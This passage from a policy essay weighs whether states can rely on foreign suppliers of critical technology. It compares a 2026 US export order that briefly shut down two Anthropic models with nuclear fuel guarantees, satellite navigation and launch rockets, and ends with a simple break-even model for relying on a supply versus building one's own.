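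Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised in those weeks. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the American government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
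- quick reports of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Foreign customers got their service back, but with no notice period and no promise about the next time. Some, however, still had no access after the legal ban was lifted. At that point, Mythos 5 was available only to a group of American organisations, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the rest of Glasswing's partners, including the foreign ones.

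The episode did little damage because Fable 5 was three days old and few people could have come to depend on it. The same letter would be far more serious if it were sent a year after a release and concerned a model that ran hospital records or benefit payments.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

American export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, as well as the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, which the rules call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private letter, without first publishing a rule, and Lutnick used that procedure.

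Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One provision lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either provision to require a licence for every foreigner. The law firm accepts that the models' reported skill at cyberattack gives the worry about foreign intelligence services some basis in fact, but the requirement also covers people who don't work for those services, such as a Canadian lawyer.

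Under API access, a model's weights never leave the provider's machines, as Rozenshtein points out. The weights are the easiest answer to what Anthropic had been exporting, since they are a file that someone could carry abroad, but a control on them would reach only the foreign engineers who work with them, some of whom would be needed to repair the fault.

The claim that remote access is itself an export is the hardest to defend. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that using software over a network was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau distinguished a release of technology from mere "potential access" to it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have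 been unnecessary if the power already existed. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The government's best reply would be that access to a model may amount to handing over the technology if a user can train a copy on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The comparison understates the problem, because distillation works better than such reconstruction and people do it on a large scale. But copying takes at least thousands of well-chosen answers, so the danger would justify limits on volume and stricter identity checks, not a ban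 on a single question from Toronto.

Rozenshtein raises a third possibility, that some individual answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. This reading fits the wording of the law better, but it doesn't match the government's letter, which named two models and no category of answers.

On access, the critics have the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on it. A legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the order was withdrawn a week later. A good legal case offers recipients little reassurance, because access can be cut off in an evening and a lawsuit takes months. The withdrawal also left BIS free to claim the same power again.

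In November the bureau addressed remote use by restricting chip exports. Under a rule described in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipping a chip is plainly an export, so the rule avoids the disputed question of whether remote use counts as one. Under the rule, a data centre on a recipient's own soil can also lose its supply of chips because of who its other customers are.

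### British testers, then a declaration

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the leading American models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, gave it no explanation.

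The British government had no contract to enforce, so it lobbied, and by 11 October the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the work of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles, an option few other countries have. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

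Britain is among America's closest allies, and its testers find faults that the American developers then fix. If they can lose access without explanation, a health ministry in a country with weaker ties to Washington has no reason to expect better. Access had already been an issue at July's NATO summit, where European governments were tired of waiting for Washington to decide which of them could use the strongest cyber models, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

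On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All nine partners are members of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The signatories support "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", fewer excessive dependencies and joint efforts against economic coercion. They plan working groups on five subjects, including AI adoption and supply chain security. The full text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

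The participants did not promise to keep supplying one another. The text sets no notice period for a cutoff, lists no acceptable reasons for one and provides no procedure for disputes. It defines sensitive technologies partly as those that would give hostile actors "undue economic leverage over the participants", but does not address the leverage that one participant may have over another. Singapore gained little protection from it. The chip rule that BIS released soon afterwards, on 16 November, added licensing requirements for five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

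China's official Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". The charge of exclusion is fair, but the more practical problem for members is that membership gives them so little certainty. American officials present Pax Silica as the opposite of coercion. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, had said that the signatories of an earlier declaration "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*.

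### Chokepoints

Helberg's phrase is close to the title of the best-known academic account of this kind of power, *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They begin with how global networks grow. Banks join the payment system that other banks already use, and internet traffic gathers where there are already good connections, so a network that looks open to everyone ends up running through a few hubs. The state with authority over those hubs can use them as a weapon, even if nobody planned them for that purpose.

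Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its control of a network hub. It can collect the information passing through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard can watch every cell. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After 2001, American agencies used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which severely damaged Iran's foreign trade.

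An AI provider's computers are a hub in this sense. The logs serve the first purpose and the power to close accounts serves the second. Keeping a second provider is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because the American government's authority over all the leading American companies is the hub that matters. A state that lost Fable 5 in June could have turned to OpenAI, but that same month Washington asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. By contrast, India could replace American enriched uranium with French because it had several governments to choose from.

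Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a hub, a state needs jurisdiction and domestic laws and agencies that can use it. The events of June 2026 suggest that the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Although the legal authority was doubtful and Anthropic objected publicly, an order that was risky to disobey was enough to make the company shut the models down that evening.

The main objection to schemes that share benefits but withhold power is that they leave the supplier with the leverage. Keeping the model weights, centrifuges or spent fuel with one supplier stops recipients from gaining leverage, but the supplier's own leverage grows with every country that comes to rely on the service. If a hundred countries cannot threaten anyone but all depend on a government that can threaten each of them, they are not obviously safer than before. They face one threat instead of many,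 and whether that is an improvement depends on which government is the supplier and what restrains it.

### The supplier's answer

Suppliers reply that they can share a dangerous technology only if access can be revoked, because a government would not allow a supply it could never stop. The June order shows some of the benefit of this power. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed, Anthropic could have stopped the model on its own machines within hours and restored it with a better filter. If the company had published the weights, the fault would have been permanent.

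Even Anthropic accepts the principle, and its complaint was about process. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Critics also said the company had brought the trouble on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said a company describing its product as a munition should expect a government to take it at its word.

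Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that the order had not gone through the usual interagency process for licences, and that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with voluntary testing. The last remark weakens the first, because a power justified by a specific danger becomes leverage when officials also describe it as a way to secure cooperation in general.

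The answer would be convincing if suppliers cut recipients off mainly for converting what they received. The record looks different.

| Case | What set off the cutoff | Had the recipient converted the supply? | Warning | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American order book, 1974 | Full enrichment plants | No | Almost none | Customers found European and Soviet suppliers |
| Tarapur | India's bomb test, then a new American law | No; the plutonium came from another reactor | About two years | France took over supply |
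| Eurodif | Revolution and a payment dispute | No | None | Iran got its money back but no uranium |
| Russian uranium | American ban after the invasion of Ukraine | No | None from Russia | Deliveries by individual permit |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak | No public evidence of it | Hours, for the company | Fable 5 back after 18 days |
| British testers | American wish to test first | No | None | Access back within weeks |

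These disputes are famous, so they aren't a random sample. They leave out quiet cutoffs for real misuse, such as the accounts that AI companies close every day. Suppliers ask for the power to cut recipients off because of the risk of conversion, but the well-known cases between governments have arisen from shortages, wars, new laws and domestic disputes. Only in Tarapur did the recipient's own weapons work play a part.

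The June order was also badly matched to its stated danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. A Chinese intelligence service would probably have used a false identity, as the operators of the distillation accounts did, so a ban by nationality would mostly have stopped honest foreigners. A recall for everyone until Anthropic had repaired the filter would have matched the danger better and given foreign customers less reason to see it as aimed at them.

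In practice the order accidentally applied to everyone, which probably helped to end it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and American customers were losing the model too. A provider that learns to verify nationality could keep serving Americans under the next order, which would then do Washington much less harm and could last much longer.

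## Whether secure access persuades states not to build their own

Every cutoff gives other recipients a reason to build their own supply. A dependable foreign supply removes that reason for states that fear a cutoff, but governments often have other motives as well.

| Motive for building | What could satisfy it | What it looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Cheaper foreign supply | The state loses interest when imports cost less |
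| Prestige | A visible national role, such as part-ownership | The state builds at a loss and advertises the result |
| Fear of cutoff | Several suppliers, stocks at home, a reserve abroad | The state bargains hard over contract terms and backups |
| Weapons option | Nothing a fuel supplier can offer | The state insists on a plant on its own soil and resists wider inspection |

Governments rarely admit to wanting a weapons option and can say they fear a cutoff instead, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. Saving money is the easiest motive to check. At roughly $200 per separative work unit, close to recent prices, a year's enrichment for a large reactor costs about $24 million, or about 5 percent of the reactor's revenue if its electricity sells for $60 a megawatt-hour. A country with one or two reactors would save almost nothing by building its own plant, even if a small plant could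 match the costs of a large one, which it usually can't.

### The Emirates renounced enrichment and Brazil kept it

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a state relying on access to nuclear fuel instead of making its own. American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before American firms can export reactors or fuel. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE bound itself not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and to buy its fuel on the international market, terms that American officials call the "gold standard". The UAE then ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. In 2012 it signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies for uranium, conversion and enrichment, so no single government could stop all of its supply.

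The UAE gave up very little, since it had no enrichment plant and no reactors at the time. In return it gained American cooperation and a reputation that made other suppliers comfortable. It can also ask for consultations on amending its agreement if the United States offers more favourable terms to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so its restraint was partly conditional on that of its neighbours.

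Brazil built its own enrichment plant even though it could buy enriched uranium on the open market. In 1974 the United States made some customers' fuel contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The next year Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The German enrichment process never became economical, and Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in secret. The military also worked towards a bomb until civilian governments ended that effort around 1990.

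The centrifuges now run at Resende. After a seventh group entered service in 2018, the plant could supply about half the fuel needs of Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two power reactors. This is too little to protect Brazil from a cutoff and probably too little to save money. Brazil also wants a nuclear-powered submarine, for which it would need fuel free of foreign conditions, and it takes pride in its own centrifuge design. In 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing parts of the plant, citing commercial secrets, but the two sides agreed on an inspection method later that year.

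Fear of losing its foreign fuel supply helped start Brazil's uranium enrichment programme, but the programme continued after fuel became easy to buy. By then Brazil had engineers and a plant, and its navy wanted both. A supply guarantee is much more likely to persuade a state that has not yet built a plant, because accepting it then means only giving up a planned project.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia ask for the option

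South Korea has about 26 power reactors and imports all its enriched uranium. It has the strongest economic case of any state now asking to enrich, since its reactors need roughly three million SWU a year, enough to use the output of a commercial plant. It also has reason to fear disruption, because its government says about 30 percent of its enriched uranium comes from Russia. Its 2015 agreement with the United States left enrichment subject to American consent. In a November 2025 joint statement, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful use.

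The weapons motive is harder to dismiss. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and abandoned it under American pressure, which included threats to its reactor projects. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans favour having nuclear weapons, because they fear North Korea and doubt that the United States would defend them. A more reliable supply of reactor fuel would not address either concern. An enrichment plant would meet a commercial need and also shorten the route to a bomb, so the government's intentions are hard to infer from the economic case for building one.

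Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, so neither price nor fear of a supply cutoff explains why it has refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment. According to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, it insists on the full rights it claims under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration's earlier offer, tied to Saudi recognition of Israel, included some form of enrichment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

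In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia concluded a 30-year agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), its text provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which the two governments may agree to allow enrichment up to 5 percent. A second study could raise the limit to 20 percent. The United States would not share centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a sealed plant that Americans would build and run, and a clause that would let Saudi Arabia enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years if the joint study concluded against building a plant. Two letters that may contain these terms remain secret.

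Specialists disagree about how much Washington has conceded. One Columbia University scholar argues in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* that the United States keeps an effective veto, because the agreement ties Saudi Arabia to American suppliers and any enrichment needs a further decision. The Arms Control Association is more worried about what lies outside the agreement. Saudi Arabia has not accepted the Additional Protocol, and the substitute for it covers only sites connected with American cooperation, so inspectors would have little power to search for a secret plant elsewhere. Details of the enrichment technology could also leak through the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator or declarations to the IAEA.

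The veto has force while the partnership lasts, but the missing inspection powers matter most if it fails. Washington could then demand its equipment and material back, but another scholar at the Columbia centre thinks it unrealistic to expect a violator to return them. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran developed one. In September 2026 The Washington Post reported an American intelligence assessment that Riyadh had not ruled out a weapons programme, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. The Columbia scholars also mention regional prestige, and a country can want both prestige and a weapon.

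In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect within the month, though a new Democratic majority in Congress could make it hard to carry out. The UAE can now argue that a neighbour has obtained better terms by holding out. Other states negotiating with Washington will notice that Saudi Arabia got a deal despite refusing the gold standard.

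### Fuel offers to Iran

Iran has probably received more offers of foreign fuel than any other state. In 2005 Russia proposed a joint enrichment company. Iran would own a share and receive fuel, but the centrifuges would stay in Russia. Iran wanted to keep some enrichment at home, and the talks collapsed early in 2006. Later that year, the major powers offered Iran a role in a Russian plant and a five-year reserve of fuel if it suspended its own enrichment, but Iran declined.

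Under the 2009 offer, Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad, Russia would enrich it further, and France would turn it into fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran. The reactor makes medical isotopes and was running out of fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. Iranian negotiators accepted the idea, but Tehran then demanded a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. Under the original plan, Iran would have given up most of its stockpile and waited about a year for fuel from France, which had already refused to supply Iran with uranium from the Eurodif plant. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself. Brazil and Turkey negotiated a revised swap that May, but Washington rejected it because Iran's stockpile had roughly doubled by then and sending away the same 1,200 kilograms was no longer reassuring.

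Iran accepted limits in 2015, when the major powers let it keep enriching at home to 3.67 percent. It sent most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return, including 60 tonnes from Kazakhstan, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026). The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

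In spring 2025 American negotiators proposed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. Iran was willing to discuss one only if the plant was in Iran. Israel's attack in June ended those talks. A year later, the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that the memorandum set on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum for dealing with the stockpile. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the memorandum would waive sanctions without ending them permanently.

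By November there was still no final agreement. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country, and that Iran had told Russia so, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). He said Iran needed the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. Later that month the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that the stockpile would stay, but said he believed "a formula can be found", according to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*.

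One such formula may resemble the 2015 terms. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, based on unnamed sources, that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own soil under a Pakistani-Qatari proposal. Iran would dilute its 60 percent uranium and readmit inspectors. Neither government has confirmed the report, and in April the White House called Iranian enrichment a "red line".

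Iran has repeatedly rejected offers that would end enrichment at home but accepted limits that let it continue, so its leaders value enrichment for more than the fuel. Wanting the option to build weapons explains this well, especially since Iran went on to enrich to 60 percent, far above its civilian needs. But the Eurodif dispute and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 also gave Iran good reasons to distrust supply promises, and since 2025 its stockpile of enriched uranium has become its main bargaining asset. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, from Israel National News, reports that Russia and China now back Iran's refusal to allow full inspections without credible guarantees against further attacks. A better fuel contract would not provide those guarantees.

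### Navigation satellites and the rocket that followed Symphonie

Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system is a simpler case because it involves no such weapons option. The United States lets anyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge, but until May 2000 it deliberately limited the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres, and it can still deny the service in a crisis.

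Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to push others to duplicate GPS. Europe built Galileo, Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The argument fits Europe best. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002 despite American objections, two years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. The free service had become much better, but the United States still controlled it. European governments also wanted contracts and jobs for their industries, so fear of denial was only one of their reasons.

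GLONASS is weaker evidence because the Soviet Union began it in the 1970s as a military system. China started BeiDou in the 1990s, and its armed forces could hardly rely on an American signal in a war with the United States. Access was unlikely to satisfy either government, for much the same reason that fuel guarantees don't satisfy a state that wants the option to build nuclear weapons.

As Britain later prepared to leave the European Union, it lost its expected access to the encrypted government service of Galileo, a system it had helped pay for. It spent money designing a national alternative but dropped the idea in 2020, when the likely cost was several billion pounds. Britain had a motive and the engineers, but it judged that building its own system was too expensive for one country.

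In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed a foreign rocket to launch Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites, because Europe's own rocket programme kept failing. The United States agreed to launch them on condition that they carried no commercial traffic, which would have competed with Intelsat, the international satellite network in which it had the largest share. France already wanted an independent launcher, but the American condition helped it persuade its partners that they could not build a satellite industry while relying on other countries' rockets. European governments approved the Ariane rocket in 1973, and it first flew in 1979.

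Ariane went on to win about half of the commercial launch market. By trying to protect one business, the United States had helped to create a competitor in another. A supplier that restricts how customers use its service, as AI companies do when they forbid customers to build competing models, may give its most capable customers the same incentive to build their own.

### Responses to the June 2026 shutdown

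The export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline gave AI companies outside the United States a selling point. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three quick responses. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

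Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. But companies take months to prepare a model, so the shutdown can have affected only the timing and marketing of releases that came within days of it. They also cite national models in Singapore and the UAE that build on Qwen, but developers there had already turned to Qwen in 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of use in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

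The shutdown strengthened an existing argument for open models. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that they are attractive partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. Woodward and Rogoyski note the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Open models still carry political risks. By July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights at home and own enough chips to run them. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 chips for that model. At the early 2025 price of an Nvidia H200, about $32,000, one installation would cost roughly $2 million before power and staff.

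Most governments can afford to run a model but not to train a leading one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for government and essential services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million. They cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that single runs will exceed $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

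Their cost figures are rough and come partly from consultants and trade sites, but national programmes point the same way:

- The UAE has reportedly deployed about $148 billion in AI investment since early 2024, yet it had to accept limits on cooperation with China as a price of American partnership.
- The European Union plans four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each, all of them imported.
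- Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

About 70 percent of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies often ends up depending on American chips instead.

By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can build last year's model for a fraction of its original cost. Such a model works well for translating documents or sorting security alerts, but less well against attackers using this year's models.

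### Dependence or duplication

Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that sharing helps poorer countries gain any power, and warn that it may keep them dependent while suppliers call it generosity. They compare it with global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually fail to obtain the resulting medicines on fair terms. A country that only receives services has little say in the rules, since it has nothing to withhold. They ask which states have bargaining power and suggest India as one, since it is a large market that American AI companies want to keep.

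The usual reply is that duplication wastes money. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against a "wasteful scramble" for national AI, and argue that a poor country gains more security from patching its software than from training a model. The plant at Resende is evidence for their view, since after decades of work it meets only part of one country's small demand for fuel. Duplication has worked better in satellite navigation. Phones now combine signals from several systems, which improves accuracy, and when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers fell back on GPS.

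Critics and sceptics are partly arguing about different things. A country can train engineers, own some computers and test foreign models without trying to match the leading developers, and this would let it switch suppliers and recognise a bad contract. Joint projects also spread the cost, as they did for the groups of states behind Urenco, Galileo and Ariane, which could not easily have paid alone. The critics are right that such capacity needs deliberate funding, because a supplier selling a finished service has little reason to help its customers become able to leave.

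### What these cases can and cannot settle

People remember these cases because a state built something or bargained loudly for the right to. More than half of the roughly thirty countries with power reactors have no enrichment plant, and most of them buy fuel without any special guarantee. Nearly every country uses foreign navigation signals and foreign rockets. Including these countries in the sample would make access look much more persuasive, although many of them could not have built their own anyway. Nobody can tell from their restraint alone whether they were satisfied with access or deterred by cost.

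In the famous cases, access worked best where the recipient had built nothing yet, had several suppliers and did not want a weapon, as the UAE appears to show. Cheaper or better service did little to persuade states whose main concern was who controlled it. Access is most clearly limited when a state wants the option of building a weapon. A fuel guarantee can even help such a state, by keeping its power reactors running while its own plant makes weapons material. Only security guarantees, inspections or the threat of serious loss address that motive.

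A state's ability to build its own system matters as much as its motive. Europe distrusted GPS and was able to build an alternative, but Galileo still took more than fourteen years from approval to its first services in 2016. Most governments that distrust American AI have no comparable alternative except Chinese or older models. Having few foreign rivals therefore doesn't show that an AI supplier's customers are content. Some may be waiting until it is easier to leave.

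## Working out whether a scheme will hold

From outside, a government that trusts its supplier looks much like one that is waiting to leave. Someone judging a proposed scheme can still work out which of the two it is likely to produce, and whether the supplier is safe, by taking these steps in order:

1. List what the recipient would still have the day after a cutoff, and how long it would need to replace the rest.
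2. Weigh the yearly risk of a cutoff against the cost of owning the capacity.
3. For each thing supplied, compare the time the recipient would need to convert it with the time the supplier would need to notice and stop it.
4. Change the terms and repeat steps 2 and 3, because a term that helps one side often hurts the other.
5. Agree in advance which events would show that the scheme is failing.

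### When relying beats building

Let h be the chance of a cutoff in any one year, L the total loss if it comes, and K the extra yearly cost of owning the capacity instead of buying the supply. Buying loses an average of h × L a year to cutoffs, so it is cheaper than owning when h is below K / L.

Suppose imported reactor fuel is worth 10 a year to a country, a cutoff would cause a one-off disruption costing 5, and the country would need five years to build its own enrichment plant. A cutoff would cost it 50 in lost fuel plus 5 for the disruption, so the total loss, L, is 55. If owning the plant costs an extra 4 a year, the break-even annual risk of a cutoff is 4 divided by 55, or about 7 percent. The country should build the plant if it expects cutoffs more often than about once in fourteen years.

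For AI, suppose a foreign service is worth 10 a year and an open-weight model the country can run itself is worth 7. A cutoff would last two years, switching would cost 2, and the country's own capacity would cost an extra 6 a year. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| Illustrative case | How L adds up | L | K | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, no other source | 5 years × 10, plus 5 | 55 | 4 | 7 percent |
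| Fuel, one-year reserve only | 4 years × 10, plus 5 | 45 | 4 | 9 percent |
| Fuel, second supplier within a year | 1 year × 10, plus 5 | 15 | 4 | 27 percent |
| Fuel, second supplier and one-year reserve | Disruption only | 5 | 4 | 80 percent |
| AI, no substitute | 2 years × 10, plus 2 | 22 | 6 | 27 percent |
| AI, open-weight substitute | 2 years × 3, plus 2 | 8 | 6 | 75 percent |

A one-year reserve barely helps on its own, because the country has to wait four more years for its plant after the reserve runs out. With a second supplier, the same reserve covers the whole gap and triples the break-even risk. A reserve therefore helps mainly by giving a country time to switch to another seller. For a country with nowhere else to buy, even three years of fuel, about what the IAEA's bank could give one reactor, would raise the break-even only to 16 percent.

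The rule is accurate only when h is small, since a country that has just lost its supply can't lose it again the next year. A break-even of 80 percent means only that relying is the better choice at any plausible risk. The rule also ignores discounting. At 5 percent a year, the loss of 55 would shrink to about 50, and the break-even would rise from 7 to about 8 percent. And it treats a new plant as instant protection, although the country stays exposed until the plant works.

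A bigger simplification is the assumption that the country doesn't want a weapon. If it valued the option to build one at 3 a year, the net cost of owning the plant would be only 1 a year, and the break-even with a second supplier would fall from 27 percent to 7 percent. If it valued the option at 4 or more, it would build the plant however reliable the supply was.

### What owning a plant costs

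*Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2006), a report from a Princeton University workshop, estimated K in dollars by comparing the cost of buying enrichment for twenty years with that of owning a sealed Urenco plant. For one large reactor, buying cost $220 million and owning cost $930 million, so K was about $35 million a year. For ten reactors the two options cost almost the same, and for twelve owning was cheaper. The estimate was rough and prices have risen since, but the economies of scale remain.

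These figures apply to a country that buys proven centrifuges. A country that develops its own can expect to pay far more. Habib and colleagues reported that, after two decades of work, Japan's commercial plant enriched uranium at twice the market price.

At the same 2006 prices, a year's supply of enriched uranium for one reactor cost about $33 million. A five-year stock would have cost $165 million, or about $13 million a year in interest at the 8 percent the report assumed. That is well under half the extra cost of a plant, and the stock would last long enough to build one. At about three reactors, the stock becomes the more expensive option, because its cost grows with the fleet while K shrinks. Either way, the country still needs a factory to turn the uranium into fuel.

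A country with one or two reactors that feared only a fuel cutoff would therefore buy a stockpile before it built a plant to make its own fuel. Habib and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from similar reasoning. States can already stockpile fuel at home, so one that considers a home stockpile inadequate will hardly be satisfied with a reserve abroad.

The illustrative fuel example probably favors the supplier too much. At $60 a megawatt-hour, a large reactor's electricity is worth about $470 million a year, more than ten times the 2006 figure for K. A country with one reactor, no stock and no other seller would break even on building its own enrichment plant if the yearly risk of a cutoff were 1 to 3 percent, depending on how much plant costs have risen. Few countries are that exposed, because several governments' companies sell enrichment. But if those sellers acted together, a fairly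 small risk would justify a plant.

### Estimating the risk and the loss

Nobody can measure h directly, and the known cutoffs are too few and too different to give a reliable average. It helps to count the governments that could order a cutoff instead of counting contracts. If two suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year, independently of each other, the chance that both stop is 1 percent. But if one government can stop both, the chance is still close to 10 percent.

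Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access in June 2026 at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on the model's developer. They recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight fallback.

AI suppliers can also fail for purely commercial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski call the leading developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They think a failing company would probably find a buyer, but the new owner might change the price or the pace of development. An enrichment company with decades of orders faces less of this risk.

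L is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what the recipient uses the supply for. An open-weight model worth 7 for translating documents might be worth only 2 for finding software flaws, where the strongest closed models are further ahead. That raises L from 8 to 18 in the AI example and lowers the break-even from 75 to 33 percent. A ministry should therefore do the calculation separately for each important use, and repeat it as its offices come to rely on the service more.

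The length of a cutoff matters as much as its likelihood. Eighteen days without a service worth 10 a year loses a customer about 0.5, while switching costs 2. A customer who switched in the first week of the June shutdown would have lost more than one who waited, but nobody knew that at the time. If a supplier can credibly say when service will return, its customers don't have to guess whether to switch.

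### The supplier's race against conversion

If the recipient breaks its promise and begins to convert what it has received, the supplier is safe as long as it can notice the breach and respond effectively before the conversion is complete.

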